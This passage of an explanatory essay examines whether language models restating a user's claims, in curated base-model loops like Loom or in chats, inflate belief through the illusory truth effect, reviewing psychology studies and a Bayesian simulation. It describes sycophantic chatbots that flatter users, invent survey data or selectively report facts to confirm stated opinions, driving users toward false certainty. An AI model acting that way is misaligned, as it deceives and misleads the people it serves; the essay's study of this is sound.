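# The illusory truth effect when a language model keeps restating a user's own ideas

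## The repetition effect and the loop in which a model restates a user's claims

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to find a statement more believable after encountering it before, even without new evidence. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with trivia that participants could neither confirm nor rule out, and have used it to help explain why advertising, propaganda and false news work. The effect might also appear in conversations with language models, where a user can read their own opinion dozens of times in an hour, restated in the model's words.

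### How psychologists measure the effect

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first demonstrated the effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. They gave college students 60 plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and similar subjects and asked how certain the students were that each was true or false. Few students would have known the answers. The statements included the true claim that lithium is the lightest of all metals and the false claim that the capybara is the largest of the marsupials (it is a rodent). The students rated 60 statements in each of two more sessions, held at two-week intervals. Twenty statements appeared in all three sessions, and the other forty were new each time. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, while ratings of the unrepeated ones did not change. Ratings rose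 for false statements as well as true ones, although the students had been given no arguments for them and had only read them before.

Most later experiments have an exposure phase, in which participants first encounter some statements, and a test phase, in which they rate old and new statements for truth. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* reports that usually half the test statements are old and half are new. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, participants read 64 statements and sorted each into a topic such as geography or sports. Immediately afterwards, they rated 16 of those statements and 16 new ones. The sorting task made sure that participants read the statements without judging their truth, which matters because someone who has already rated a statement for truth may try to give a consistent answer later.

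Researchers compute the effect in two ways. The between-items measure is the average truth rating of repeated statements at test minus that of new ones. The within-items measure is a statement's rating at test minus its rating at exposure, which requires people to judge truth at both points.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, used the between-items measure. Participants saw 50 trivia statements between one and nine times each and rated how interesting they were. A week later, the 51 people in the final sample rated the truth of those statements and 50 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. Old statements averaged 4.49 and new ones 3.76, so the effect was 0.73 points. Hassan and Barber rotated the statements so that each was old for some participants and new for others, since otherwise the old set might simply have been more plausible.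 The effect had a Cohen's d of 1.00, or one standard deviation, but many of the old statements had appeared several times, and the pooled figure across studies is closer to half that. Because the effect is a difference in averages, a participant can contribute to it without firmly believing any of the statements.

Repetition can also make people like a thing more, or find it more important, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) separates this from illusory truth by collecting ratings of importance, sentiment and interest alongside ratings of truth. A rise in truth ratings alone counts as illusory truth, and a rise in all four counts as mere exposure. The study tested four language models, which did not behave alike, and the ratings are not evidence about people. The same check would still be useful in studies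 of people, because someone who has spent an evening on an idea may well find it more interesting without thinking it any truer, and a careless questionnaire would not distinguish the two.

### The curated loop

In a curated loop, a person writes, a model generates continuations, and the person keeps the ones they like and continues from there. The practice grew up in 2020 around GPT-3, a base model, meaning a language model trained to continue text but not trained further to act as an assistant. Such a model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, randomly draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same passage can produce different continuations.

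GPT-3's first public outlet was AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that showed one continuation at a time. One heavy user wanted to see several side by side and to keep more than one, and built an interface called Loom for the purpose. The code's publisher, socketteer, in *loom*, describes a tree-based writing tool with a command that generates any chosen number of "children", or continuations of the current passage. A linear view shows the selected thread as one running text, and a tree view shows it among its branches. A step in the loop goes like this:

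1. The user writes a claim, or the opening of a passage that contains it.
2. The model generates several continuations of everything written so far.
3. The user reads them and keeps one, perhaps after a small edit.
4. The kept text joins the passage, and the model continues from the longer version.

The user's claim stays in the text that the model continues, along with every kept passage that agrees with it. A base model produces a plausible continuation of that text without endorsing the claim. After a page that argues for something, the plausible continuation is often more of the same argument.

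Loom's developer has described working mostly by selecting continuations, sometimes writing only half a sentence or a single word. Each step usually offered fewer than five continuations but could offer more than a hundred, and the next choice came within a paragraph or so. The largest tree reached about 10,000 pages, and its longest thread was about 300 pages.

The same person also describes where the interface came from. While they were still frustrated with AI Dungeon, a character in one of the generated stories explained a "Loom of Time", and an operating manual for it appeared later in that branch. By the developer's account, the manual expressed an idea they already had, and it could not have appeared without their own choices among the continuations. This is a clear example of a user's idea coming back in somebody else's voice. The developer recognised what had happened, but the account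 doesn't show whether they believed the idea any more strongly afterwards.

Unlike in a curated loop, the model in an ordinary chat is usually an assistant trained to answer the user, and it gives one reply at a time under its own name. Users can ask for another reply but usually respond to the first, so there is little selection. The screen also shows who wrote what, whereas in a curated loop the user's words and the model's run together in one text, and a week later it may be hard to tell who wrote which sentence. However, an assistant can agree with the user openly, which a continuation of an essay has less occasion to do.

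### An invented session, with numbers

In an invented session, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a user writes that small teams make better software than large ones. At each of twelve steps, the model generates five continuations, and the user reads them all and keeps one. Half of the continuations are restatements, meaning passages that repeat an earlier claim, in the same or other words, without new evidence for it. An example is "Four people will write a cleaner program than forty." The other half change the subject, raise an objection or describe how a particular large team organises its work.

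Suppose a user goes through twelve steps, each offering five continuations, and the number that restate the user's claims alternates between two and three. The user then reads 60 continuations, 30 of them restatements, and always has both kinds to choose from. How many restatements they keep depends on how they choose.

| How the invented user chooses | Restatements read | Restatements kept |
|---|---|---|
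| Always takes something else | 30 | 0 |
| Picks at random | 30 | 6 on average |
| Is twice as likely to take any given restatement as any given alternative | 30 | about 8 on average |
| Always takes a restatement | 30 | 12 |

The third row is perhaps the most realistic, since people tend to like passages that agree with them. With two restatements and three alternatives, the chance of keeping a restatement is 4 in 7. With three restatements and two alternatives, it is 3 in 4. Over six steps of each kind, the expected number of restatements kept is 3.4 plus 4.5, or about 8.

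The two counts differ because the user reads all five continuations but keeps only one. In laboratory studies, an exposure is a statement that someone has read, so the closest equivalent here is the count of 30 restatements. The finished document contains only 8, and studying it alone would miss the 22 that the user read and discarded. Kept passages stay on the screen, however, and if the user looks back over each kept restatement once, the exposures rise from 30 to 38. The model also builds on kept passages in the next step, so in a real session the share of restatements would probably rise over time instead of staying at one half. The count of 30 is too high for a user who skims, for example by glancing at two continuations and taking the third.

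If half the replies in a twelve-reply chat were restatements, the transcript would contain six and the user would read all six. The same model, behaving the same way, therefore exposes the loop user to five times as many restatements.

Either number is large compared with those in most of the research. Hassan and Barber note that almost all studies used three repetitions or fewer. Their own second experiment used up to 27, and the gains shrank as the number of repetitions increased. A 2026 review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, excludes studies in which people saw a statement more than once before the test, so its results describe the effect of one earlier exposure rather than the 30 that the invented user has had.

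### Where the loop departs from the laboratory

The number of exposures is a difference of degree, and experimenters can simply raise it. Four other differences go deeper.

In the loop, the model repeats a claim the user has already made, whereas experimenters choose statements about which participants have no settled view, so that ratings are free to move. A user who opens a session by asserting something may already rate it 6 on a six-point scale, and repetition could not raise that rating. The user's wish to be consistent is also present from the first message, an influence that *The Trajectory of Truth* used a sorting task to avoid. Opinions may not behave like trivia, either. In the first experiment of *That's just like, your opinion, man*, 181 people rated true information, misinformation and general opinions. Overall, repeated statements averaged 4.50 and new ones 4.31. Repetition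 raised ratings of misinformation from 3.84 to 4.33 and of true information from 5.09 to 5.25, but repeated opinions averaged only 3.93. If the three types counted equally in the overall averages, new opinions must have averaged about 4.0, so repetition did not raise ratings of opinions. These were other people's opinions, so the experiment did not test the effect of repeating a person's own.

The loop also differs from the 1977 study in that the user mostly reads paraphrases, whereas the students were given the same sentences again verbatim. Experimenters do study paraphrases (the 2026 review includes repetition of the gist as well as of the words), but they write them carefully to keep the meaning fixed. A model's continuations can change the meaning, so that "small teams make better software" may become "large teams cannot make good software" by the eighth step. A user who now accepts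 the stronger sentence has come to believe something they never wrote.

The user did not type the model's continuation, so it can read like agreement from a second person, and five continuations that agree can read like agreement from five people. A source is independent only if its agreement does not derive from the person or text it agrees with. The continuations are not independent, both because the model was continuing the user's own text and because the user then picked the continuation they liked. Users may know this and still respond to the passage as they would to a colleague's remark.

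Finally, a model usually adds material when it restates a user's claim, whereas the test phase of a trivia experiment repeats the same short sentence. The model may open with approval, supply an example, or cite a survey that does not exist. Assistants also have a known tendency to agree with and flatter the user, called sycophancy.

This last difference makes it necessary to distinguish restatement from persuasion. A model can persuade by giving reasons. If it tells the user about a real study on team size, the user may believe the claim more strongly and may be justified, because they have learned from evidence. The invented survey is a bad kind of persuasion, since it works by looking like evidence. Only a passage that restates the claim and adds nothing tests the effect of repetition. In practice, a single paragraph can contain the claim, a compliment and a made-up statistic. If the user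 rates the claim higher after a session than before it, the ratings alone can't show whether the increase came from any of these or from an hour of the user's own thinking.

Setting persuasion aside, two questions remain. The first is whether such a loop raises belief through repetition alone, compared with the same user writing the same claim and then spending the hour on continuations about something else. The second is whether rewording and an apparent outside source add to the effect of repetition. The comparison for this is a user who reads the claim just as often, but in the original words and clearly marked as their own.

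## What theories of the effect predict for reworded and outside repetition

The main theories of the illusory truth effect all predict that a claim seems truer when people read it again. They disagree about whether it matters if the wording changes or the claim seems to come from somebody else, because they attribute the effect to different things: how easily people read the words, how easily they grasp the meaning, how well the parts of the claim fit together in memory, or how many people seem to agree with it.

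### Ease of reading and ease of understanding

The most common explanation is processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in a statement. People take in a statement more easily the second time they read it. They notice the ease but not its cause, and treat it as a sign that the statement is true. According to Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people make this mistake because they are more sensitive to their feelings than to what produced them. Ease is sometimes a fair guide, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one, but repetition produces the same feeling without giving the claim any more support.

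If this explanation is right, other things that make a statement easier to process should also make it seem truer. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews several experiments that found this. In one, people judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true more often when the text contrasted strongly with the background than when the contrast was moderate. In another, people believed an aphorism more when it rhymed.

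People also seem to learn the connection between ease and truth. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach trained one group on familiar facts and falsehoods, making the false statements easy to read and the true ones hard to read. Afterwards, the group was more likely to judge hard-to-read statements true. When the test varied repetition instead of visual contrast, the group was likewise more likely to judge new statements true than repeated ones.

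Fluency is perceptual when the words are easy to perceive and conceptual when the meaning is easy to grasp. A paraphrase preserves conceptual fluency better than perceptual fluency, because the sentence looks new but its meaning is familiar. Pillai and Fazio argue in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* that verbatim repetition should raise belief more than paraphrased repetition if perceptual fluency causes the effect, and that the two should raise belief equally if conceptual fluency causes it. In either case, the number of people making the claim should not matter. Pillai and Fazio thought both kinds of fluency contribute, so before their first experiment they predicted that verbatim repetition would raise belief more.

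Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) argue in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* that conceptual fluency affects judgments of truth more than perceptual fluency does. The two are hard to compare fairly, though, since a change in colour contrast may have less effect than a repetition simply because it is a weaker manipulation.

### Links between ideas in memory

Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, propose that people judge a statement by its references, the ideas in memory that its words refer to. Reading "small teams make better software" brings to mind what the reader knows about small teams and about software, and links the two. When the reader sees the statement again, its references are already linked, so it seems coherent and the reader judges it true. On this theory, repetition increases fluency by strengthening those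 links.

Prior knowledge can have a similar effect. *The illusory certainty* gives the example "The California Condor is the world's largest bird of prey." Someone who knows only that condors are large and that California has large birds of prey may find the claim convincing, although neither fact shows whether it is true.

Unkelbach and Rom tested the theory in five experiments. The first three showed that the number of references and their coherence both affected judgments of truth. In the fourth, people also gave higher truth ratings to new statements that shared references with statements they had already seen. The fifth used conditions where the theory predicts no effect of repetition.

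Pillai and Fazio point out that the referential theory and conceptual fluency make the same predictions for faithful paraphrases. The referential theory is more useful when a restatement changes the meaning. According to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Udry and Barber add the condition that the meaning must stay consistent across repetitions. Two statements that mention the same things may not produce the effect if they connect those things in inconsistent ways.

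This condition separates model continuations that look alike. "Four people will write a cleaner program than forty" should strengthen the user's claim about small teams, but "Small teams ship more bugs than large ones" should not, although it mentions the same things. "Large teams cannot make good software" is harder to classify because it agrees with the user but goes further. Under Udry and Barber's condition, reading the user's milder claim many times should do little to make this stronger one seem true.

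Reading the stronger claim may still raise belief in the milder one, because people draw inferences from statements they have merely read. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, tested this with 24 pairs of statements about history. In one pair, the false premise "The Tour de France has been held every year since its inception in 1903" implied that the race took place during both world wars. In other pairs, the premise implied that a true statement was false. One group of participants first saw premises in a quiz they knew was true-or-false, so they had no reason to believe them, and later rated the implied statements.

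The ratings moved in the direction the premise implied, up for some statements and down for others, whereas familiarity with the topic should have raised them all. The evidence from the first experiment was weak, as the 95% interval for the effect of implication ran from 0.00 to 0.35 on the scale of the statistical model. In the second, the estimate was 0.38, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.55. *Illusory implications* reports the same pattern across three preregistered experiments and concludes that fluency cannot easily explain it. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, also found that repetition affected inferred statements, and interpreted this using the referential theory.

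A user of the loop could therefore come to believe claims that no continuation stated. For example, after an hour of reading that small teams are better, they may find it more plausible that their employer should break up a forty-person department, even if the text never mentioned that department.

### The number of people who seem to agree

Repetition could also increase belief through perceived consensus, a person's estimate of how many others believe a claim. According to Pillai and Fazio, this would require a person to remember whether one source or several made the claim, interpret several sources as broad agreement, and treat that agreement as a sign of truth. They consider the last step well supported, because earlier studies found that people responded to agreement among experts and among peers. They are less sure of the first two when the repetitions are far apart, as in a news feed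 with unrelated posts between them.

The loop makes the first step, noticing agreement, easier because a user of a branching interface can see five continuations together. At the second step, the user would be mistaken to count one program's five continuations as five opinions. When one assistant agrees over the course of a long chat, the user is less likely to think that several people agree, but may still think that one other person does.

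The table compares the accounts' predictions. Those marked "stated" are in Pillai and Fazio's paper, and those marked "derived" follow from the steps above. Pillai and Fazio's first experiment varied the wording without showing any source, so the second-column predictions for the fluency accounts and the referential theory depend on the assumption that naming a single source makes no difference.

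| Account | Verbatim, one source | Reworded, one source | Reworded, several sources | User's own claim, returned by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual fluency | Belief rises (stated) | Smaller rise than verbatim (stated) | Smaller rise than verbatim (stated) | Small rise unless the model keeps the user's words (derived) |
| Conceptual fluency | Belief rises (stated) | Same rise as verbatim (stated) | Same rise as verbatim (stated) | Rise, but smaller if the user knows why the passage feels easy (derived) |
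| Referential theory | Belief rises (stated) | Same rise as verbatim (stated) | Same rise as verbatim (stated) | Little rise unless the passage adds new links (derived) |
| Perceived consensus | Little or no rise (derived) | Larger than verbatim if the wording suggests several authors (stated), otherwise no larger (derived) | Larger rise than verbatim (stated) | Rise only if the user counts the model as another voice (derived) |

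Pillai and Fazio's results favoured conceptual fluency, since neither new wording nor extra sources made a difference. But their participants read news headlines, so the last column needs separate reasoning.

A user will find their own idea easy to understand, but may also know why. Reber and Unkelbach cite evidence that fluency affects judgments of truth most when the ease is surprising. They also describe a study in which people judging the size of cities ignored their recognition of a name when they knew the city was famous for some other reason, as with Chernobyl. A passage clearly marked as the user's own idea should therefore have less effect than one whose unfamiliar style hides where the idea came from. So even on the conceptual fluency account, new wording could matter, because it can hide why the idea is easy to understand.

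The referential theory suggests that what the model adds may matter more than what it repeats. The user already linked small teams with good software before the session, so repeating the link may have little effect. An anecdote about a four-person company gives the claim a new connection, which may make it seem more coherent to the user even if the model invented the anecdote.

All of these predictions are about averages. *The truth revisited* finds that in most experiments some people judge repeated statements less valid than new ones, beyond what chance variation would explain. A user who gets suspicious on reading the same point for the tenth time would not be unusual.

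### How far belief ought to move

Bayes' rule helps us judge whether a rise in belief is a mistake by showing how large a rise the evidence justifies. The odds on a claim after seeing some evidence should equal the odds before, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

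Suppose the user gives the claim about small teams a probability of 0.40, and the model restates the claim because it is continuing a text that argues for it. If the model would have produced the restatement whether or not small teams are better, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.40, even after thirty such restatements.

Now suppose the user treats each restatement as the opinion of an independent colleague who is 1.5 times as likely to agree if the claim is true as if it is false. Each restatement then multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.60, 0.69, 0.77 and about 0.84 after five restatements. After the 30 in the invented session, it would exceed 0.9999. The arithmetic is correct, but 1.5 is the wrong likelihood ratio for these restatements.

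The ratio may be above 1, since a model trained on text about real software teams might restate true claims somewhat more readily than false ones. Even so, five continuations would not count as five independent opinions. If the first continuation has a ratio of 1.5 and the other four only reflect the same training, all five together still have a ratio of 1.5, and the user's confidence should rise only to 0.50.

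Selection weakens the evidence further. Suppose, generously, that the five continuations are independent and that each agrees with the user 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. The likelihood ratio for one continuation chosen at random is 1.5. But the user keeps an agreeing continuation whenever there is one, and the chance that at least one of the five agrees is 99% if the claim is true and 92% if it is false. The likelihood ratio for the kept passage alone is therefore only about 1.07, enough to raise the user's confidence in the claim from 0.40 to 0.42. A user who counted how many of the five agreed could learn more, but the finished document contains only the kept one.

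### When ease is a good guide to truth

Reber and Unkelbach also use Bayes' rule, to argue that treating fluency as a cue to truth is often reasonable. They consider only statements a person has encountered before, and assume that an encounter makes true and false statements equally fluent. The probability that a fluent statement is true then equals the proportion of true statements among those the person has encountered. If more than half of those are true, people who trust fluent statements will be right more often than chance.

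The benefit can be modest. In one cited experiment, students judged repeated statements true about 60% of the time. If 90% of the statements people meet are true, judging them true at that rate would make people right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4).

Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons for thinking that most of the statements people meet are true. A question usually has one true answer and many possible false ones, so the true answer should come up more often than any particular false one. The Great Pyramid, for example, has one present height, but people could invent many wrong ones. Speakers also generally say what they believe. Reber and Unkelbach mention advertising and political campaigns as exceptions, since both can repeat false claims on purpose.

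Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) make a related argument in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*. In their formal model, giving more credence to repeated statements improves accuracy when the source is credible, meaning that it is likely to tell the truth but sometimes makes errors.

The loop undermines these reasons. A true statement about the pyramid recurs because many people have checked the same fact, whereas a claim in the loop recurs because the user wrote it at the start, whether or not it is true. A base model continuing an essay also isn't stating its beliefs, so the user lacks the usual reason for trusting testimony. And the user has removed many of the passages that might have corrected the claim.

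A well-informed user may still begin with mostly true claims and be right to trust most of the passages that feel easy, but that accuracy comes from what the user knew before the session. Reber and Unkelbach's calculation also ignores the number of exposures, treating a statement seen twice as no more fluent than one seen once. Their argument can justify some trust in a familiar claim, but it gives no reason to trust the claim more after the thirtieth restatement than after the first.

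### A rational user with a flattering chatbot

A user's confidence can also grow without any illusion. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a user who always updates by Bayes' rule. The user and a chatbot discuss a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

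1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to their current belief. A user who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so with probability 0.6.
2. The bot privately draws two data points relevant to the question, like two headlines from the day's news.
3. The bot reports one data point. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whichever report would most increase belief in the opinion just stated, even if that report is false.
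4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins.

The simulated users start undecided, giving a probability of 0.50 that vaccines are safe, which is the true answer. Each data point favours the true answer with probability 3/5. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

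The first simulated user is naive and assumes every reply is impartial, so they give each report a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), the same as each restatement in the example about small teams. Suppose the user happens to say that vaccines are dangerous and the bot supports this. The user's belief in the false answer rises from 50% to 60%, which makes them more likely to state it again and receive more support. Their belief reaches 99% once reports favouring the false answer outnumber the others by 12.

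With an impartial bot, this happens to fewer than 1% of users. The rate is significantly higher when 10% of replies are sycophantic, and it reaches 50% when all of them are. A bot that invents data at random also misleads users, but less often, which suggests that agreeing with the user does harm beyond that of the falsehoods themselves.

Restricting the bot to true data reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the bot can still choose which of its two data points to report. By chance, 40% of data points favour the false answer, and an impartial bot would report them at that rate. When a user has just stated the false answer, a truthful sycophant can report a supporting fact whenever at least one of its two data points favours that answer, which happens 64% of the time. The naive user doesn't know that the bot selected the fact.

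Chandra and colleagues also simulate an informed user, who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how often it is. Far fewer of these users end up confident in the false answer. The share who do is still significantly above the impartial baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies are sycophantic. It falls when 60% or more are, because the user can then detect the flattery quickly. If the bot is also truthful, the share is significantly above the baseline when at least 20% of replies are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder for the user to detect than invention.

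The results for naive and informed users deserve different weight. The naive user reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the bot, and the largest effects depend on that assumption. The informed user's assumptions are correct, which limits how often they can go badly wrong. If they start out 50% confident and have a correct model of the evidence, they can reach 99% confidence in a false answer at most about 1 time in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy they considered possible. That could still affect many people if the chatbot has a billion users, as Chandra and colleagues note about small increases in general.

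They also describe their ideal users as an upper bound on how well people could resist sycophantic chatbots. This doesn't follow for every real person, since someone who ignores the chatbot altogether cannot spiral. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* notes that the model reduces complex beliefs to a binary question and leaves open how often real users spiral.

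The model is still a rival explanation for any rise in belief after a long session. Its simulated users don't judge claims by how fluent or familiar they feel. They change their minds because the bot gives them new data every round and they misjudge how it chose the data. Real sessions often contain new material too, so a user who believes a claim more strongly afterwards may have been responding to that material rather than to repetition.

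The two explanations differ most clearly when a restatement adds nothing. If the user knows that the model would have restated the claim whether or not it was true, the Bayesian account predicts no change in belief, while the fluency accounts still predict a rise. If the user instead takes the restatement as an impartial opinion, both predict a rise, and belief ratings alone are not enough to tell them apart. To separate them, an experimenter could show users that the same model restates the opposite claim just as readily. This should remove the part of the rise that comes from misjudging the model and leave the part that comes from ease of processing.

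## Truth-rating experiments on the size and limits of the effect

Truth-rating experiments give a rough idea of how much a model's restatements raise belief, if they do so through repetition alone. The experiments cover single and repeated exposures, delays of up to a month, and claims that readers had reason to doubt.

### The average across studies

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, by Ye and colleagues, is the largest summary, combining 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for small-study effects, the average effect is a Hedges' g of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

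Small-study effects occur when small studies report larger effects than big ones. A likely cause is selective publication, since a small study reaches statistical significance only if its effect happens to be large, and researchers often leave nonsignificant results unpublished. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* found significant results in 96% of studies, a suspiciously high share. To correct for small-study effects, Ye and colleagues used PEESE, a method that relates each effect to its squared standard error and estimates what a study with no sampling error would have found.

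The method becomes less accurate when studies differ widely, as these do, so 0.37 is less certain than its interval suggests. Ye and colleagues also had to fill in missing statistics, including standard deviations for 136 effect sizes. The average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the values they used.

Sampling error accounts for only about 15% of the variation in results. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that 95% of them lie between roughly -0.5 and 1.25. Repetition therefore lowers ratings in some settings, including some experiments that gave participants signs that a statement was false. The study design features that Ye and colleagues coded explain about 37% of the differences between studies. The effect depended on what participants did when they first read a statement, but it did not differ reliably between verbatim and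 paraphrased repetition.

The average effect also varied with the kind of statement. It was 0.41 for ordinary statements such as trivia but only 0.17 for news headlines, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.34. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because researchers often don't select headlines for being hard to judge, and because the look of a social media post may make readers more careful. A third category, opinions and marketing claims, is closer to what a user writes in a curated loop. Its average was 0.47, but this is based on 12 effect sizes and has an interval from 0.20 to 0.73.

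The previous meta-analysis, by Dechêne and colleagues in 2010, covered 51 studies and found an average effect of 0.53 on the between-items measure, the only one that Ye and colleagues use. The correction lowers the newer figure of 0.37, and the newer collection includes more headlines, so the drop doesn't mean that people have become harder to influence.

A standardised effect is easier to picture as points on a rating scale. In most of the experiments described below, participants' average ratings have a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points, so an effect of 0.37 equals between a quarter and two fifths of a point. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr looked at 17 studies that used six- or seven-point scales and were published since the 2010 meta-analysis. They found effects from 0.13 to 1.30 points, with a mean of 0.45. These effects are uncorrected, which may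 be why they are somewhat larger.

### The number of exposures

The meta-analysis leaves out heavier repetition, so the evidence on it comes from a few individual studies. The most useful is by Hassan and Barber, whose two trivia experiments gave these mean ratings on the six-point scale, a week after exposure:

| Exposures before the test | Mean rating, first experiment (51 people) | Mean rating, second experiment (57 people) |
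|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, 27 exposures raised ratings by 1.23 points. The first exposure added 0.62 points and the next eight added 0.52. The last 18 added only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line, meaning that each doubling of exposures adds about the same amount. Such a curve never levels off completely, but the later gains soon become too small to matter.

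In the invented session with 30 restatements, the user would reach the ninth restatement during the fourth of the twelve steps. If the user's claim behaved like trivia, repetition alone would add little in the remaining eight steps. The effect of reading 30 restatements would also be less than five times the effect of reading the chat user's six. Hassan and Barber's participants rated statements 0.73 points higher than new ones after five or seven exposures and 1.23 points higher after 27, which is less than twice the effect, although the two figures come from different experiments.

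The rise in rated truth is also steepest at the first encounter with an unfamiliar claim. Someone who types an opinion into a model has probably had it in mind for a while, so the model's restatements may add little to how true it seems.

### When repetition backfires

Hassan and Barber found no decline in ratings even after 27 exposures, but they describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which repetition partly backfired. Participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system, in which the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times. In Koch and Zerback's statistical model, repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief in the claim.

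This happened when a speaker with an interest in the claim repeated it within a single article, where readers could easily notice the repetition. Hassan and Barber's statements had no speaker and appeared in random order among dozens of others. DiFonzo and colleagues presented their statements as rumours in a story, and belief still rose over as many as nine repetitions, though they used only one statement for each number of repetitions.

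Research on advertising points to a similar limit. According to a meta-analysis that Hassan and Barber cite, attitudes improve over about ten exposures to an advertisement and then worsen. Another found that liking for an initially neutral stimulus peaks at about 62 exposures. Neither measured belief, so we can't use either number to predict when a restated claim would start to lose credibility.

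A user might become suspicious of an assistant that praises every message, as Koch and Zerback's readers did of the founder. A user who asks a base model to continue their own essay has less reason to suspect persuasion, because they requested the text and chose which parts to keep. People could therefore resist repetition less in a curated loop than in an interview, but neither study tested this.

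### How long the effect lasts

Henderson, Simons and Barr tested the same people immediately after they read the statements, and again after a day, a week and a month. They analysed ratings from 567 participants, of whom 507 completed the last test. Each repeated statement appeared in only one of the four tests, alongside new statements. Participants rated each statement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Time since first reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference | Participants who rated repeated statements higher |
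|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 75% |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 72% |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 71% |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 61% |

Across all four tests, the average truth rating was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. The effect shrank by more than half within a week but was still statistically significant after a month.

The meta-analyses don't show such a clear decline. Dechêne and colleagues found no relationship between delay and the size of the effect. Ye and colleagues report averages of 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after longer delays, but most of the differences are not significant. These averages come from different experiments, with different statements and tasks. Henderson, Simons and Barr varied only the delay, so their result is better evidence of how delay changes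 the effect, but the exact sizes they found may not carry over to other materials. A week after a single exposure, Hassan and Barber's participants still rated old statements 0.5 to 0.6 points above new ones, on a shorter scale.

The decline is also evidence about whether people discount a feeling of ease when they know its cause. If they do, the effect should be weakest immediately after reading, when they best remember having just seen the statement. Henderson and colleagues found it strongest then, and conclude that their results challenge this idea. Knowing that the model is repeating their ideas may therefore not protect users. However, the participants saw statements from no particular source, and recognising a sentence differs from recognising one's own idea.

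A user who judges their idea at the end of a session does so when the effect of repetition is probably near its peak. Waiting a week should help, unless they reread the saved text in the meantime, which adds new exposures. We don't know how quickly the effect of 30 exposures fades, because Henderson and colleagues showed each statement only once before its test.

### Repetition in daily life

People don't usually encounter claims by rating trivia for an hour, so Fazio, Pillai and Patel, in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, sent people trivia by text message. Participants in the United States received five messages a day for 15 days and replied to each with a rating of how interesting it was. On day 16, they rated the truth of the statements from 1 to 6. The analysis included 435 people and ten statements, half of them true. Counting the final survey, participants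 saw each statement 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, so a statement seen once was new to them on day 16.

Each doubling of views added about 0.25 points, or roughly one point between 1 view and 16. (The paper describes this as the increase per unit of the natural logarithm, but in its coding one step is a doubling.) Repetition raised ratings of true and false statements about equally, even though participants knew from the start that some of the messages would be false. True statements averaged 4.81 and false ones 3.87, so people could still partly tell them apart.

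This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on a single questionnaire session. The messages were still isolated facts rather than parts of an argument.

Fazio and colleagues also compared statements that arrived on consecutive days with ones spread over the two weeks, and found no difference. The consecutive messages came just before the survey, so their recency may have offset any disadvantage of being close together. They were still a day apart, whereas a language model can restate a user's idea several times within a minute, and spacing may matter more at such short intervals.

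Fazio and colleagues used a computer model of memory to investigate why the gains shrink. The model's predictions did not match the curve when it stored every exposure equally well, but they matched much better when it stored each repetition less completely than the one before. People may store less because they pay less attention to a sentence they have already read, although Fazio and colleagues stress that a good fit doesn't prove this. If this explanation is right, a reworded restatement could have more effect than a verbatim one after many repetitions, because people may pay more attention to new wording.

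### Claims that people know or believe to be false

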